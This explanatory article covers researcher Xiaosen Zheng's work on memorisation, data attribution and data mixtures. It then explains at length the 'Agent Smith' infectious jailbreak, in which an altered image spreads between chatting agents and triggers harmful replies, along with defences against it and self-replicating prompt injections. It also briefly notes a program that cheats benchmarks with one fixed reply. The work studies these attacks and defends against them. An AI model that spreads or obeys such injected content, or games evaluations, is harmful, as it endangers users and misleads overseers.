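# Xiaosen Zheng: career and research on training data, jailbreaks and multi-agent safety

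## Who is Xiaosen Zheng, and where has Zheng worked?

Xiaosen Zheng is a machine learning researcher who did doctoral work in Singapore and studies the safety of AI systems and the data they learn from. Zheng co-wrote eight papers between 2022 and 2025. Some are about how particular training examples shape what a model produces. Others show how harmful behaviour can pass between AI systems that communicate with one another, or how far safety defences and automatic tests can mislead the people who rely on them. Zheng's research focus is listed as "Data-Centric AI and AI Safety" on Zheng's personal page and as "Interpretability and Safety" on the code-hosting site GitHub. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does.

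Most of this work concerns language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model learns to do this from training data, a very large body of text. After this training, it will continue almost any text, including instructions for doing harm, so developers usually train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The result is called an aligned model. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with jailbreaks or otherwise, to find its weaknesses before others do. An agent is a model that has memory and tools and can act or exchange messages, so a jailbroken agent can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text.

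### Education and Sea AI Lab

Zheng earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Central South University in China in 2019, then went to Singapore Management University (SMU) for a doctorate in computer science under Jing Jiang, who specializes in language processing. SMU awarded Zheng its Presidential Doctoral Fellowship for the 2022 and 2024 academic years. Jiang has since moved to Canberra, according to the Australian National University's *ACL VP-elect Jing Jiang will help steer the future of natural language* (2026).

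Zheng and Jiang alone wrote the first paper of the doctorate, a 2022 study of how language models memorise training examples. The next five papers came from a collaboration with Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singapore internet company Sea. Zheng was a research intern there (listed on the personal page only as "research experience") and worked with Tianyu Pang, Chao Du, Qian Liu and Min Lin. Jiang, Pang and Lin co-wrote all five.

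Two of the five papers are about training data. One introduced D-TRAK, a method for scoring how much each training image contributed to a generated one, and the other introduced RegMix, a way to choose the proportions of web text, code and other data in a training set. The remaining three are about different kinds of red-teaming. Agent Smith simulated a jailbreak spreading through a large population of agents. Another paper describes attacks that broke aligned models and the defences around them, and the last describes a program that scored high on automatic benchmarks while giving the same reply to every question.

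Zheng may have published earlier work. The *Xiaosen Zheng* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists three papers from 2018 to 2020 on electricity demand, traffic flow and location privacy, all co-authored by Li Kuang. The dates roughly fit Zheng's time as an undergraduate, but Zheng's personal page leaves out all three papers, and such bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name.

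### The present post

Zheng's personal page still describes Zheng as a fifth-year doctoral student. It mentions reviewing for 2025 conferences, so someone edited it that year, but it omits the two papers that appeared that autumn, which list different affiliations for Zheng.

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Longtao Zheng and colleagues, 2025), dated 2 September, lists Xiaosen Zheng at TikTok in Singapore. (Longtao Zheng is a different person, at Nanyang Technological University.) The following month, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) listed Xiaosen Zheng at Sea AI Lab and SMU. The October paper probably credits the places where Zheng did the work, rather than indicating that Zheng had left TikTok within weeks. Its subject follows directly from D-TRAK, all five of its authors have a Sea AI Lab affiliation, and papers often come out well after the research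 behind them. Qian Liu, a colleague from the Sea AI Lab group, is also listed at TikTok on the September paper, which fits with Zheng having moved there. It is unclear whether Zheng was at TikTok as an employee or an intern.

The date of Zheng's doctorate and Zheng's current post are both unconfirmed. The first page of Singapore Management University's *Academic Research PhD Graduates' Profiles & Placements* does not include Zheng, but it lists no 2025 or 2026 graduates either, so the absence means little. The CSAuthors bibliography *Xiaosen Zheng* has eleven papers up to October 2025 and no thesis. The only 2026 entry in ML Anthology's *Zheng, Xiaosen* is the conference version of SimpleTIR, which does not show where Zheng worked after 2025. TikTok in Singapore is the best guess for late 2025, and anything later would be speculation.

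The eight papers that can be confidently attributed to Zheng are listed below. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher. ACL is the main conference on language processing, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the large general conferences in machine learning.

| Paper | Venue and year | Zheng's place |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* | ACL 2022 | First of two |
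| *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (D-TRAK) | ICLR 2024 | First of five |
| *Agent Smith* | ICML 2024 | Second of eight, equal with the first and third |
| *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* | NeurIPS 2024 | First of six |
| *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* | ICLR 2025, oral | First of six, equal with the second |
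| *RegMix* | ICLR 2025, spotlight | Second of eight, equal with the first |
| *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* | Preprint, 2025 | Third of five |
| *SimpleTIR* | ICLR 2026 | Fifth of seven |

"Oral" and "spotlight" mark papers that the conference organisers chose for special presentation. Zheng's page lists no talks, interviews or essays, so the opinions published under Zheng's name come from joint papers and are shared with co-authors.

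### SimpleTIR: training a model to reason with code

The TikTok paper differs somewhat from the rest because it is about making models more capable, not about jailbreaks. "TIR" stands for tool-integrated reasoning. The model writes some reasoning and Python code, an interpreter runs the code, and the model continues from the printed result. After several such turns, it gives a final answer. This is useful because language models make mistakes in long calculations that Python can do exactly.

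Xue and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward based on its overall success. Training then makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. They started from a base model, which has had no alignment training, and gave it no worked examples of tool use. Other groups train on such examples first, which steadies the training, but Xue and colleagues wanted to avoid this because they think it confines the model to the examples' style of reasoning.

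Without the examples, training was stable with a single turn but badly unstable over several. Scores collapsed, and the gradient (the signal that sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the model) repeatedly spiked. Xue and colleagues traced the problem to the interpreter's output, which can differ greatly from the text the model was trained on. With that output in its input, the model starts to produce tokens to which it gave very low probability. Those tokens then become part of the input for the next turn, which makes the problem worse. In one attempt that they plotted, probabilities were high in the first turn and fell in parts of the second and third, and the fourth turn was gibberish. The standard precaution of leaving the interpreter's output out of the training signal was not enough, because by then the model's own output also contained low-probability tokens.

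Improbable tokens disrupt training partly because their weights can become very large. The algorithm weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that produced the attempt. If the older version gave a token one chance in a million and the current one gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100. A safeguard limits these ratios, but it sets no upper limit for attempts with a negative score.

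The gradient also contains the factor √(1 − 2P(c) + ΣP(j)²), where P(c) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If P(c) is close to 1, the sum is too, so the factor is close to 0 and little changes. If the chosen token was very unlikely and another token had a probability close to 1, the factor is close to its maximum, √2.

Another problem is that each attempt gets only one reward, at the end. If the model writes gibberish in its fourth turn, the algorithm also penalises the good reasoning in its first. Over many attempts, the model learns to avoid extra turns and goes back to answering in one.

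SimpleTIR filters out attempts that contain a void turn, which Xue and colleagues define as one in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Such a turn might contain half-written code or repeated text, or break off early. Void turns are rare in successful attempts and common in those that collapse. Before each update, the algorithm discards the whole of any attempt that contains one. This keeps many low-probability tokens out of the gradient and avoids penalizing the sound early turns of an attempt that later collapsed. The fix amounts to choosing which data the model learns from, which connects the paper to Zheng's other interests.

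SimpleTIR scored 50.5 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, while a text-only baseline scored 22.1. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Because that model is small, this 2025 result is best read as evidence about the training method, not about what the strongest models can do.

Xue and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from access to Python. Training over several turns with no filter reached only 20.8, slightly below the text-only baseline, even though they took the best score from each unstable run. Access to code therefore didn't help until training was stable. They also tried more obvious filters. Leaving out the least probable tokens gave 23.3, and leaving out those with the highest ratios gave 26.3. In another variant, the model stopped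 as soon as it produced a void turn, but the failed attempt stayed in the training batch; this scored 26.1. That result is the most informative because it suggests that stopping early does little by itself and that the failed attempt has to be removed from the batch.

The case for doing without worked examples is weaker. With a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleTIR scored 59.9 on the same test, while ReTool, a rival method that begins with worked examples, scored 67.0. ReTool also started from a model already specialised in mathematics, so the two are not strictly comparable, but Xue and colleagues accept that worked examples give a large boost. They argue that training without them produces more varied reasoning. They used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to label the reasoning in correct answers from both systems. By those labels, 38.0% of SimpleTIR's answers and 25.8% of ReTool's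 included self-correction, while 46.5% of SimpleTIR's and 18.9% of ReTool's built up a solution step by step. These counts depend on one model's labels, and on this test at least, the greater variety did not bring a higher score.

Xue and colleagues also warn that void turns may not be a usable warning sign for the filter in other kinds of task. They are easy to recognise when every useful turn must contain either code or an answer. The researchers also capped attempts at ten turns, and more complex work by agents may need many more.

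## How does training data shape what a model does?

A model may label a training example correctly because it has learned a general pattern, or because it has memorised that example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman counted an example as memorised if the model labels it correctly after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. He argued that good performance can depend on memorisation because real data has a long tail of rare, unusual cases, with too few of each kind to reveal a pattern. A model that memorised the ones it saw will do better on similar cases later. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found evidence for this long-tail theory in image recognition.

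Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on text. They used a small language model, DistilBERT, for three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. Retraining the model once for every missing example would take thousands of runs, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

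memorisation score = −∇P(y|x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example with input x and label y. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, ∇ marks a gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the model's parameters would shift if z counted slightly less in training. Multiplying by ∇P(y|x) turns that shift into a change in the probability of the correct label. A high score means the model's confidence in the label depends heavily on training on z.

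The most memorised examples were unusual. Positive phrases made up 35.80% of the text in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, but only 14.92% in the least memorised tenth. Within a review, the model had to memorise the words that conflicted with the overall sentiment, such as "tremendous promise" in a review that goes on to condemn the film.

Zheng and Jiang then removed the most memorised 30% of film reviews and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 after they removed a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. This supports the theory, although the difference for film reviews was less than a point. Zheng and Jiang acknowledge that it also creates a privacy dilemma. Accuracy partly depends on memorised examples, but these can contain sensitive information that an attacker might detect.

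### D-TRAK: tracing an image to its training data

The memorisation score measures an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example. Data attribution is more general and scores how much each training example contributed to any given output. Zheng, Pang and colleagues applied it to image generators in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), while Zheng was an intern at Sea AI Lab. One of their aims was to help artists and other data contributors get fair credit or payment.

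A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. In training, it receives an image with random noise ε added and predicts that noise as ε̂. The training loss is the squared difference between the two, ‖ε̂ − ε‖², averaged over many noise levels, or timesteps.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the losses of retrained models. Zheng and colleagues drew 64 random halves of the training data and trained new models on each. They measured these models' loss on the image in question, and predicted that loss for each half by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. An LDS of 100% means the predictions put the 64 losses in exactly the right order, and 0% means they don't help to order them.

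TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates attribution scores without all this retraining. It relies on the approximation that a network's output changes linearly with small changes to its parameters. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, had already adapted it to individual steps of the denoising process. Zheng and colleagues applied it to the finished image, as follows:

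1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the image in question and for every training image. Each gradient has one number per parameter, or 35.7 million numbers for the smaller models in the study.
2. Compress every gradient to 32,768 numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Score each training image z by φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z). Here φ(x) is the compressed gradient of the image in question, φ(z) is that of the training image, and Φ stacks those of the whole training set. The middle term discounts directions that many training images share.

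A training image scores highly if the parameter changes that matter for it also matter for the image in question, and if few other training images have the same effect.

Zheng and colleagues found by chance that they could improve the scores by replacing the loss in step 1 with ‖ε̂‖², the squared size of the model's noise prediction. They named this version D-TRAK. The change had no theoretical justification. LDS tests predictions of the loss, so the gradient of the loss is the natural choice. ‖ε̂‖² ignores the true noise, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model's prediction is. The table gives LDS percentages on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small pictures of cars and horses. Validation images are real pictures held back from training.

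| Method | Validation, 10 timesteps | Validation, 100 timesteps | Generated, 10 timesteps | Generated, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 11.42 | 23.59 | 5.78 | 15.87 |
| D-TRAK | 26.79 | 33.74 | 18.82 | 25.67 |

D-TRAK did better with 10 timesteps than TRAK did with 100, while computing about a tenth as many gradients. It also outperformed TRAK on photographs of faces and on paintings from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. But scores fell with more data. On the full CIFAR-10 set of 50,000 pictures, D-TRAK scored only 20.56 on validation images with 100 timesteps.

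In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each of 60 generated images, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same random seed. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the old and new images was 8.97 with D-TRAK and 5.90 with TRAK. Their similarity according to CLIP, a model that compares images by their content, was 0.881 with D-TRAK and 0.943 with TRAK. D-TRAK had therefore found training images that had more effect on the result, and its advantage wasn't limited to LDS.

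To find the source of the advantage, Zheng and colleagues compared the two gradients. The gradient of the loss is 2(ε̂ − ε)ᵀ∇ε̂, and that of the squared size is 2ε̂ᵀ∇ε̂. Both contain ∇ε̂, which describes how the prediction responds to each parameter, but they weight it differently. The researchers tried a range of weights of the form ηε̂ − (1 − η)ε. TRAK, which corresponds to η = 0.5, scored worst. Scores rose as η moved away from 0.5 in either direction, even towards η = 0, where the weight is only random noise. The researchers inferred that the loss gradient loses some of the information in ∇ε̂.

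Zheng and co-authors admitted that they could not satisfactorily explain why D-TRAK beats TRAK, or tell whether a better choice exists. They concluded more broadly that a method derived from simplified theory can do worse on real neural networks than one with no derivation.

### A theoretical reply

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. Suppose someone removes one training image and retrains the model. The change in loss compares how far the old and new predictions are from the true noise. But two predictions can be equally far from the true noise and still be very different from each other, just as two towns can lie 50 kilometres from a capital in opposite directions. The model's behaviour can therefore change while the loss stays almost the same.

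On this account, ‖ε̂‖² works better because it leaves out the target. Its weakness is that it still reduces a prediction with thousands of values to a single number. Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) instead estimates ‖ε̂ − ε̂₋ᵢ‖², where ε̂₋ᵢ is the prediction of a model trained without image i. It again uses compressed gradients to avoid retraining. On CIFAR-2 validation images, DAS scored 33.90 with 10 timesteps and 43.08 with 100, well above D-TRAK.

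Lin and colleagues also tested their premise directly. They removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model and regenerated 60 pictures. The change in each picture correlated more strongly with the change in the noise prediction (0.485) than with the change in loss (0.257).

This is good evidence that the loss is a poor guide to changes in the picture. It is less clear why D-TRAK also does better on LDS, because LDS in these experiments measures changes in the loss itself. Lin and colleagues argue that DAS can predict those changes too, and its scores support this. But their argument only partly resolves the original puzzle of why the loss's own gradient predicts the loss so poorly.

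### Attribution without the model

TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS all need the model's parameters, which owners of closed models do not share. Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that could help protect copyright without access to the parameters, so their Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA) compares only the images.

NDA builds on a mathematical result about denoising. For a fixed training set, the best possible prediction is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image. A model that followed this rule exactly would only reproduce its training images. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli derived a version that applies the rule to small patches, so that pieces of different images can combine into a new image.

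NDA uses these weights as attribution scores. It adds noise to the generated image and takes a patch around each pixel. For each of these patches, it gives every patch in the training set a weight that falls off exponentially with the squared distance between the two. For each training image, it adds up the weights of the 100 closest patches, sums the results over the generated image and averages them over five noise levels. It also compares half-resolution copies to pick up larger shapes. Because the score comes from patches, a user can see which part of a training image matched.

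On CIFAR-2 validation images, NDA scored 24.88, while a simple comparison using CLIP scored 8.54. NDA's score is close to D-TRAK's with 10 timesteps but well below D-TRAK's with 100. Zhao and colleagues used the 10-timestep score in their main comparison, so their claim that NDA closely matches gradient-based methods is generous. They also chose the patch sizes using validation images. On generated images, with no further tuning, NDA scored 15.91.

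NDA did better on the removal test. Removing the training images it chose changed the generated pictures more than removing D-TRAK's choices did by pixel distance (a median of 8.43 against 7.68), and about as much by CLIP similarity.

NDA gives the same result for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues accept that it is, in a narrow sense, a "principled guess" about influence, and they compare it to the way people judge which pictures inspired another. Its results are therefore evidence of resemblance more than of cause. NDA also requires the training set, which the owner of a closed model may also keep private.

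### Could attribution decide who gets paid?

Researchers were still a long way from this in 2026. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) suggest that attribution could be used to pay royalties for generated music, but judge current methods too unreliable for real-world adoption. They also found that a model retrained without a random 40% of its data produced strikingly similar pictures from the same seeds. One artist's contribution to a typical picture may therefore be too small to measure. Their method trains a copy of the model to forget the generated picture, then identifies the training images on which the copy has become worse. It beat earlier methods, including those in the TRAK family, on three datasets.

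Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to attribution. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a program to imitate a slower gradient-based method. The program attributes a picture in milliseconds, less time than the model takes to generate one. The slower method uses the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues tried almost the same thing in 2023, using the average output, which scored about as well as the squared size. They had no justification for using the average then, but the method now has a derivation.

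A single score per image may also be the wrong measure, because one training picture might contribute the subject of a generated image and another its style. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. When they looked for the source of the shape, only 1% of D-TRAK's top ten results were triangles, compared with 37% for DAS and 92% for their own method, which scores each concept separately. The test puts D-TRAK at a disadvantage because D-TRAK wasn't designed to separate concepts, but a fair payment scheme might need a method that does. Even DAS's 43.08 comes from a set of only 5,000 tiny pictures. Scores like these can help an investigator find likely influences, but they are too imprecise for dividing money.

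### RegMix: choosing the data mixture

Developers of large language models also have to choose a data mixture, meaning the proportions of whole sources in the training set. Testing many mixtures on a full-sized model would cost far too much. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, tested them on tiny models instead:

1. They trained 512 models with one million parameters each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 sources. Each model saw a billion tokens.
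2. They measured each model's loss on ordinary web text.
3. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts this loss from the proportions in the mixture. Their preferred version combined many decision trees.
4. They used the regression to search a large number of simulated mixtures, which takes seconds, and averaged the 100 best.
5. They trained a large model on the result.

The method assumes that data mixtures keep the same ranking at different model sizes and lengths of training. Liu and colleagues checked this with 64 models 1,000 times larger and trained on 25 times as many tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 97.12%. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed for one of the larger ones.

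They then compared ways of choosing a data mixture for a model with a billion parameters. "Human choice" is the mixture that the dataset's creators selected. DoReMi is an earlier automatic method that trains a single small model for much longer and adjusts the proportions during training.

| Choice of mixture | Average score on 14 benchmarks | Operations spent choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 45.1 | None |
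| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Web text only | 46.8 | None |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

RegMix outperformed DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation. It also beat human choice on most tasks with models of seven billion parameters. The comparison with DoReMi is not entirely even, because Liu and colleagues rescaled DoReMi's published proportions to fit the 17 sources, which they say may have hurt its score. Web text alone is a more informative comparison, because it took no computation to choose and achieved 1.7 points of RegMix's 2.2-point gain over human choice.

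Performance on web text was a better guide to benchmark scores than performance on Wikipedia, which Liu and colleagues had expected to be the best guide because many people regard it as high-quality text. Some interactions between sources were also hard to foresee. For example, according to a simple linear regression, adding philosophy papers improved performance on every other source.

Later researchers have mostly refined the method. *Olmix* (2026) notes that two other groups used the same kind of regression in 2025. It also compares different kinds of regression and finds that the best choice depends on the number of small models. A simpler log-linear formula fit best overall, but the comparison of fit used at most 118 small models. RegMix used 512, and its decision trees benefited especially from more small models, so the finding applies mainly to developers who train fewer of them.

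*RegMix-D* (2026) extends RegMix to mixtures that change during training. All 26 versions tested beat the original, and RegMix-D still did better when it used only a quarter as much computation for the small models. Increasing the size of the small models from one million to 120 million parameters made almost no difference, which supports RegMix's use of tiny ones.

According to *LinMix* (2026), a drawback of every method of this kind is the computing time needed to train the small models, though this becomes a smaller share of the final model's training time as that model grows. In one worked example, 512 small models take about 100 hours of processor time, or 4% of the 2,500 hours needed for the final model. *LinMix* also raises a problem for RegMix's central assumption, because how widely the best mixture spreads across helpful sources depends on the benchmark, the amount of data available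 and the length of training. A ranking from short runs may therefore not hold in a much longer one, especially if the best sources start to run out.

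## Can one compromised agent affect a million others?

An agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its training data, and other agents can add to that memory. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated how harmful material in one agent's memory could spread. An altered image held by one agent passed to others in ordinary chats and caused harmful replies. The researchers called this an infectious jailbreak. Zheng was one of the paper's three equal first authors.

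Most of the simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that takes both images and text. Each agent had an invented personality, a record of its last three chats and room for ten images. In every round, the simulation randomly split the agents into pairs, each with a questioner and an answerer. The questioner picked an image from its memory and asked about it. The answerer replied and kept a copy of the image, which pushed out its oldest one. The attacker only had to plant the first image.

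### The spread model

Gu and colleagues modelled this in the same way as an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. A carrier that asks a question infects a clean partner with probability β, and each carrier recovers with probability γ per round, for example because newer images have pushed out the harmful one. The share then changes as follows:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

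A population of N agents holds N/2 chats per round. In any one chat, the chance that the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not is c(1 − c), so each round produces about (N/2) × βc(1 − c) new carriers. Dividing by N gives the first term. It is halved because an agent can catch the image only while answering, which it does in half of the rounds on average. The recovery term is not halved, because a carrier can recover in either role.

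While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1 and their number grows exponentially. Starting from a single carrier, the number of rounds needed to reach a given share is:

T = 2/(β − 2γ) × (ln N + k)

Here k depends on the target share and the two rates, but not on N. Making the population a thousand times larger therefore adds a fixed number of rounds. With β = 1 and γ = 0, that number is 2 × ln 1,000, so a billion agents take about 14 more rounds than a million. The equation treats time as continuous, which makes the spread slightly too fast. In whole rounds, the number of carriers can grow by at most half each time, and the difference is about 17 rounds, so a larger population still offers very little protection.

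### What a defence has to achieve

A carrier asks questions in half of the rounds, infects a clean partner with probability β and stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average. Early on, each carrier infects about β/(2γ) others. If β > 2γ, this number is above one, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β ≤ 2γ, the infection dies out, no matter how many agents carried the image at first.

Suppose β is 0.4 and γ is 0.1. Carriers then settle at 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half of the population. A defence that doubles γ to 0.2, or instead halves β to 0.2, would eliminate them, but slowly, because it only just meets the condition. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.2, a population that began half infected would still have about 8% carriers after 50 rounds. Raising γ to 0.3 would reduce that to less than 0.2%.

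Gu and colleagues presented this condition as a test for any proposed defence, but they had no defence that passed it. They described the danger as "previously unnoticed" and called the design of a practical defence "an open and urgent question". They also criticised the "reckless" deployment of such agents on a large scale, and acknowledged that their published code could help people carry out the attack.

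### The simulations

Gu and colleagues planted the image in one agent in each population of 256. They tried two versions of the chats. In the more varied version, 17% to 21% of agents had given a harmful reply by round 8, about 90% by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. In round 24 itself, about 98% gave one. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only replies that matched a preselected harmful sentence word for word. An attacker who jailbroke one new agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the population after 32 rounds.

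The attack also worked in a mixed population, where half of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP. Almost all agents of both kinds were infected by the end. This suggests that using a variety of models may not be enough protection. However, the attacker in this test knew both models, and the attack might have failed on a third model that the attacker didn't know.

Smaller image memories slowed the spread, as the model predicts, because a carrier loses the harmful image sooner. When agents could store two images, about half gave harmful replies in round 16, compared with 78% to 90% when they could store ten. The share took about 23 rounds to reach 90%, rather than 17 or 18. Reducing the memory size therefore raised γ, but not nearly enough to meet the defence condition.

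In some unsuccessful runs, the image kept spreading while harmful replies became rare or stopped. In the model, an agent can carry the image without misbehaving, so a defender who monitors only replies could miss many carriers.

In the best-known result, a run with a million agents, almost all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. According to the main text, the run started with the same image in 1,024 agents to save computation, although the caption of the paper's main chart describes it as starting from one randomly chosen agent. Going from one carrier to 1,024 would take 14 to 17 rounds even with β = 1 and γ = 0, so a run that began with one agent would probably need more than 40 rounds. That is still fast, and the smaller runs did begin with one agent, but the claim that one agent can infect a million rests on the equation as well as the simulation.

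### What the simulation leaves out

Random pairing is close to ideal for spreading an infection, because any agent may meet any other in the next round. Agents at work are more likely to deal with the same few partners, so an infection can run out of new agents to reach. In other networks, one message can reach many agents at once. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, works more like this. Its agents check a shared feed about every 30 minutes, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Neither arrangement fits the equation, and it isn't obvious which would spread a jailbreak faster.

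Gu and colleagues recognised that the constant rates are another simplification. In a real outbreak, operators would presumably notice and start switching agents off or clearing their memories, which would raise γ. An attacker could then raise β again with a new image.

LLaVA-1.5 had some alignment, and refused about 95% of harmful requests when the researchers made them directly. But the version used in most runs had only seven billion parameters, and all the agents in a run usually shared it. The agents also stored every image they received without checking it. The simulation is good evidence that this design is unsafe, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with the agents of 2026.

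### Later defences

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence against infectious jailbreaks. It needs only a few protected agents. When one of them detects a suspicious reply, it makes a harmless replacement for the image that caused it. The replacement then spreads through the same chats, displaces the harmful image in agents that carry it and protects the others.

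Wu and colleagues protected four of 128 agents in the same kind of simulation, with the same 2023 model. By round 50, 0% to 3% of agents were misbehaving, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. The detector missed 12.5% of harmful replies in a single check, but this mattered little because the protected agents encountered the harmful image repeatedly.

Cowpox cures infected agents more than it prevents infection. The protected agents must encounter the harmful image before they can respond, and by then it has spread widely. At the peak, 55% to 78% of agents were misbehaving at once, and by round 32 at least 83% had been infected at some point. If those agents could send money or delete files, a recovery by round 50 would come too late to prevent the damage. Protecting 16 agents instead of four lowered the peak to about 40%.

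In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object that Cowpox replaces one dominant image with another, so the cured agents all end up discussing the same thing. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged this problem themselves. Ma's team proposes instead that each agent check its own memory by rehearsing several chats in different personas before the real one. A clean agent's rehearsals vary, while an infected agent's are much alike. If the check finds an infection, the agent either deletes its latest image or uses binary search to find the harmful one in its memory.

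With this defence, at most seven of 128 agents (5.47%) were ever infected, and four of those had carried the image from the start. Every agent has to run the check, which takes extra computation, whereas Cowpox needs access to only a few agents. The check also wrongly flagged 6.67% of clean agents in at least two of the tests. Together, the two papers largely answer Gu and colleagues' call for a defence within the simulated world of *Agent Smith*. Ma and colleagues also ran tests on three other models, including InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, which are newer than LLaVA-1.5 but similar in size. Neither paper includes a test of its defence on a real network.

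### Newer agents and real networks

Gu and colleagues also tried to spread a jailbreak through written instructions alone, but it infected no agents. By 2026, text had become a more serious route of infection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and pass on in ordinary messages. These spread only if the receiving agent accepts the idea and repeats it to others, whereas the memory system in *Agent Smith* copied the image automatically.

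Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on a team of six coding agents, and on chains of agents that met briefly in pairs and lost their conversation history between sessions. Some ideas survived ten steps along a chain, although many weakened or changed on the way. Ideas spread under much the same condition as in *Agent Smith*. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread to more agents once each agent meets more than 1/p others.

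Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chains, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability did not guarantee resistance. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. When the first infected coding agent could contact only one teammate, few of the others adopted the idea, which suggests that random pairing exaggerates the danger.

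Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them, which is the most useful finding for defenders. The warning still worked when the researchers developed new messages specifically to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea. Agents were easier to infect if they could rewrite their own standing instructions, or if they had no task to do.

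Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for spread on the real Moltbook and found several attempts, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their own text-only attempts failed on a local copy of the site, partly because agents were more suspicious of social media and partly because other posts diluted the message. Moltbook is probably the closest thing so far to the population imagined in *Agent Smith*, though its size is uncertain. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number of agents interacting at its peak in the tens of thousands, while *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes a claim of 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of the launch. The same paper cites a report that identified 506 prompt injection attacks on the site. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads, such as a post or an email,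 and most are not designed to spread.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI found prompt injections that get agents to copy them, and disclosed them in September, about three months later. OpenAI found them using GPT-Red, a model it trained to red-team its other models automatically. In simulated tests, an agent carried out a harmful instruction and also copied it into an outgoing email or a file, where another agent might read it. The published examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infections, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations. It is now training its models to resist this kind of copying. Cross notes that outside commentators doubt training will be enough, and some recommend limiting which agents can send messages or change files.

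Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be "real but currently limited", which fits this evidence better than the alarm of 2024. One of their reasons is that attackers seldom need an infection yet. Compromising one coding agent may already give access to the machine the whole team uses, and flooding a social network with posts is easier than designing a post that spreads by itself. That could change if companies give sensitive permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents. An established infection would also be hard to remove, because any agent left uncleaned could restart it. A harmful idea still has to jailbreak each agent it reaches, so ordinary jailbreak defences should also slow its spread if they can withstand a determined attacker. Zheng's paper on few-shot jailbreaking gives reason to doubt that they can.

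## Can safety defences and benchmark scores be taken at face value?

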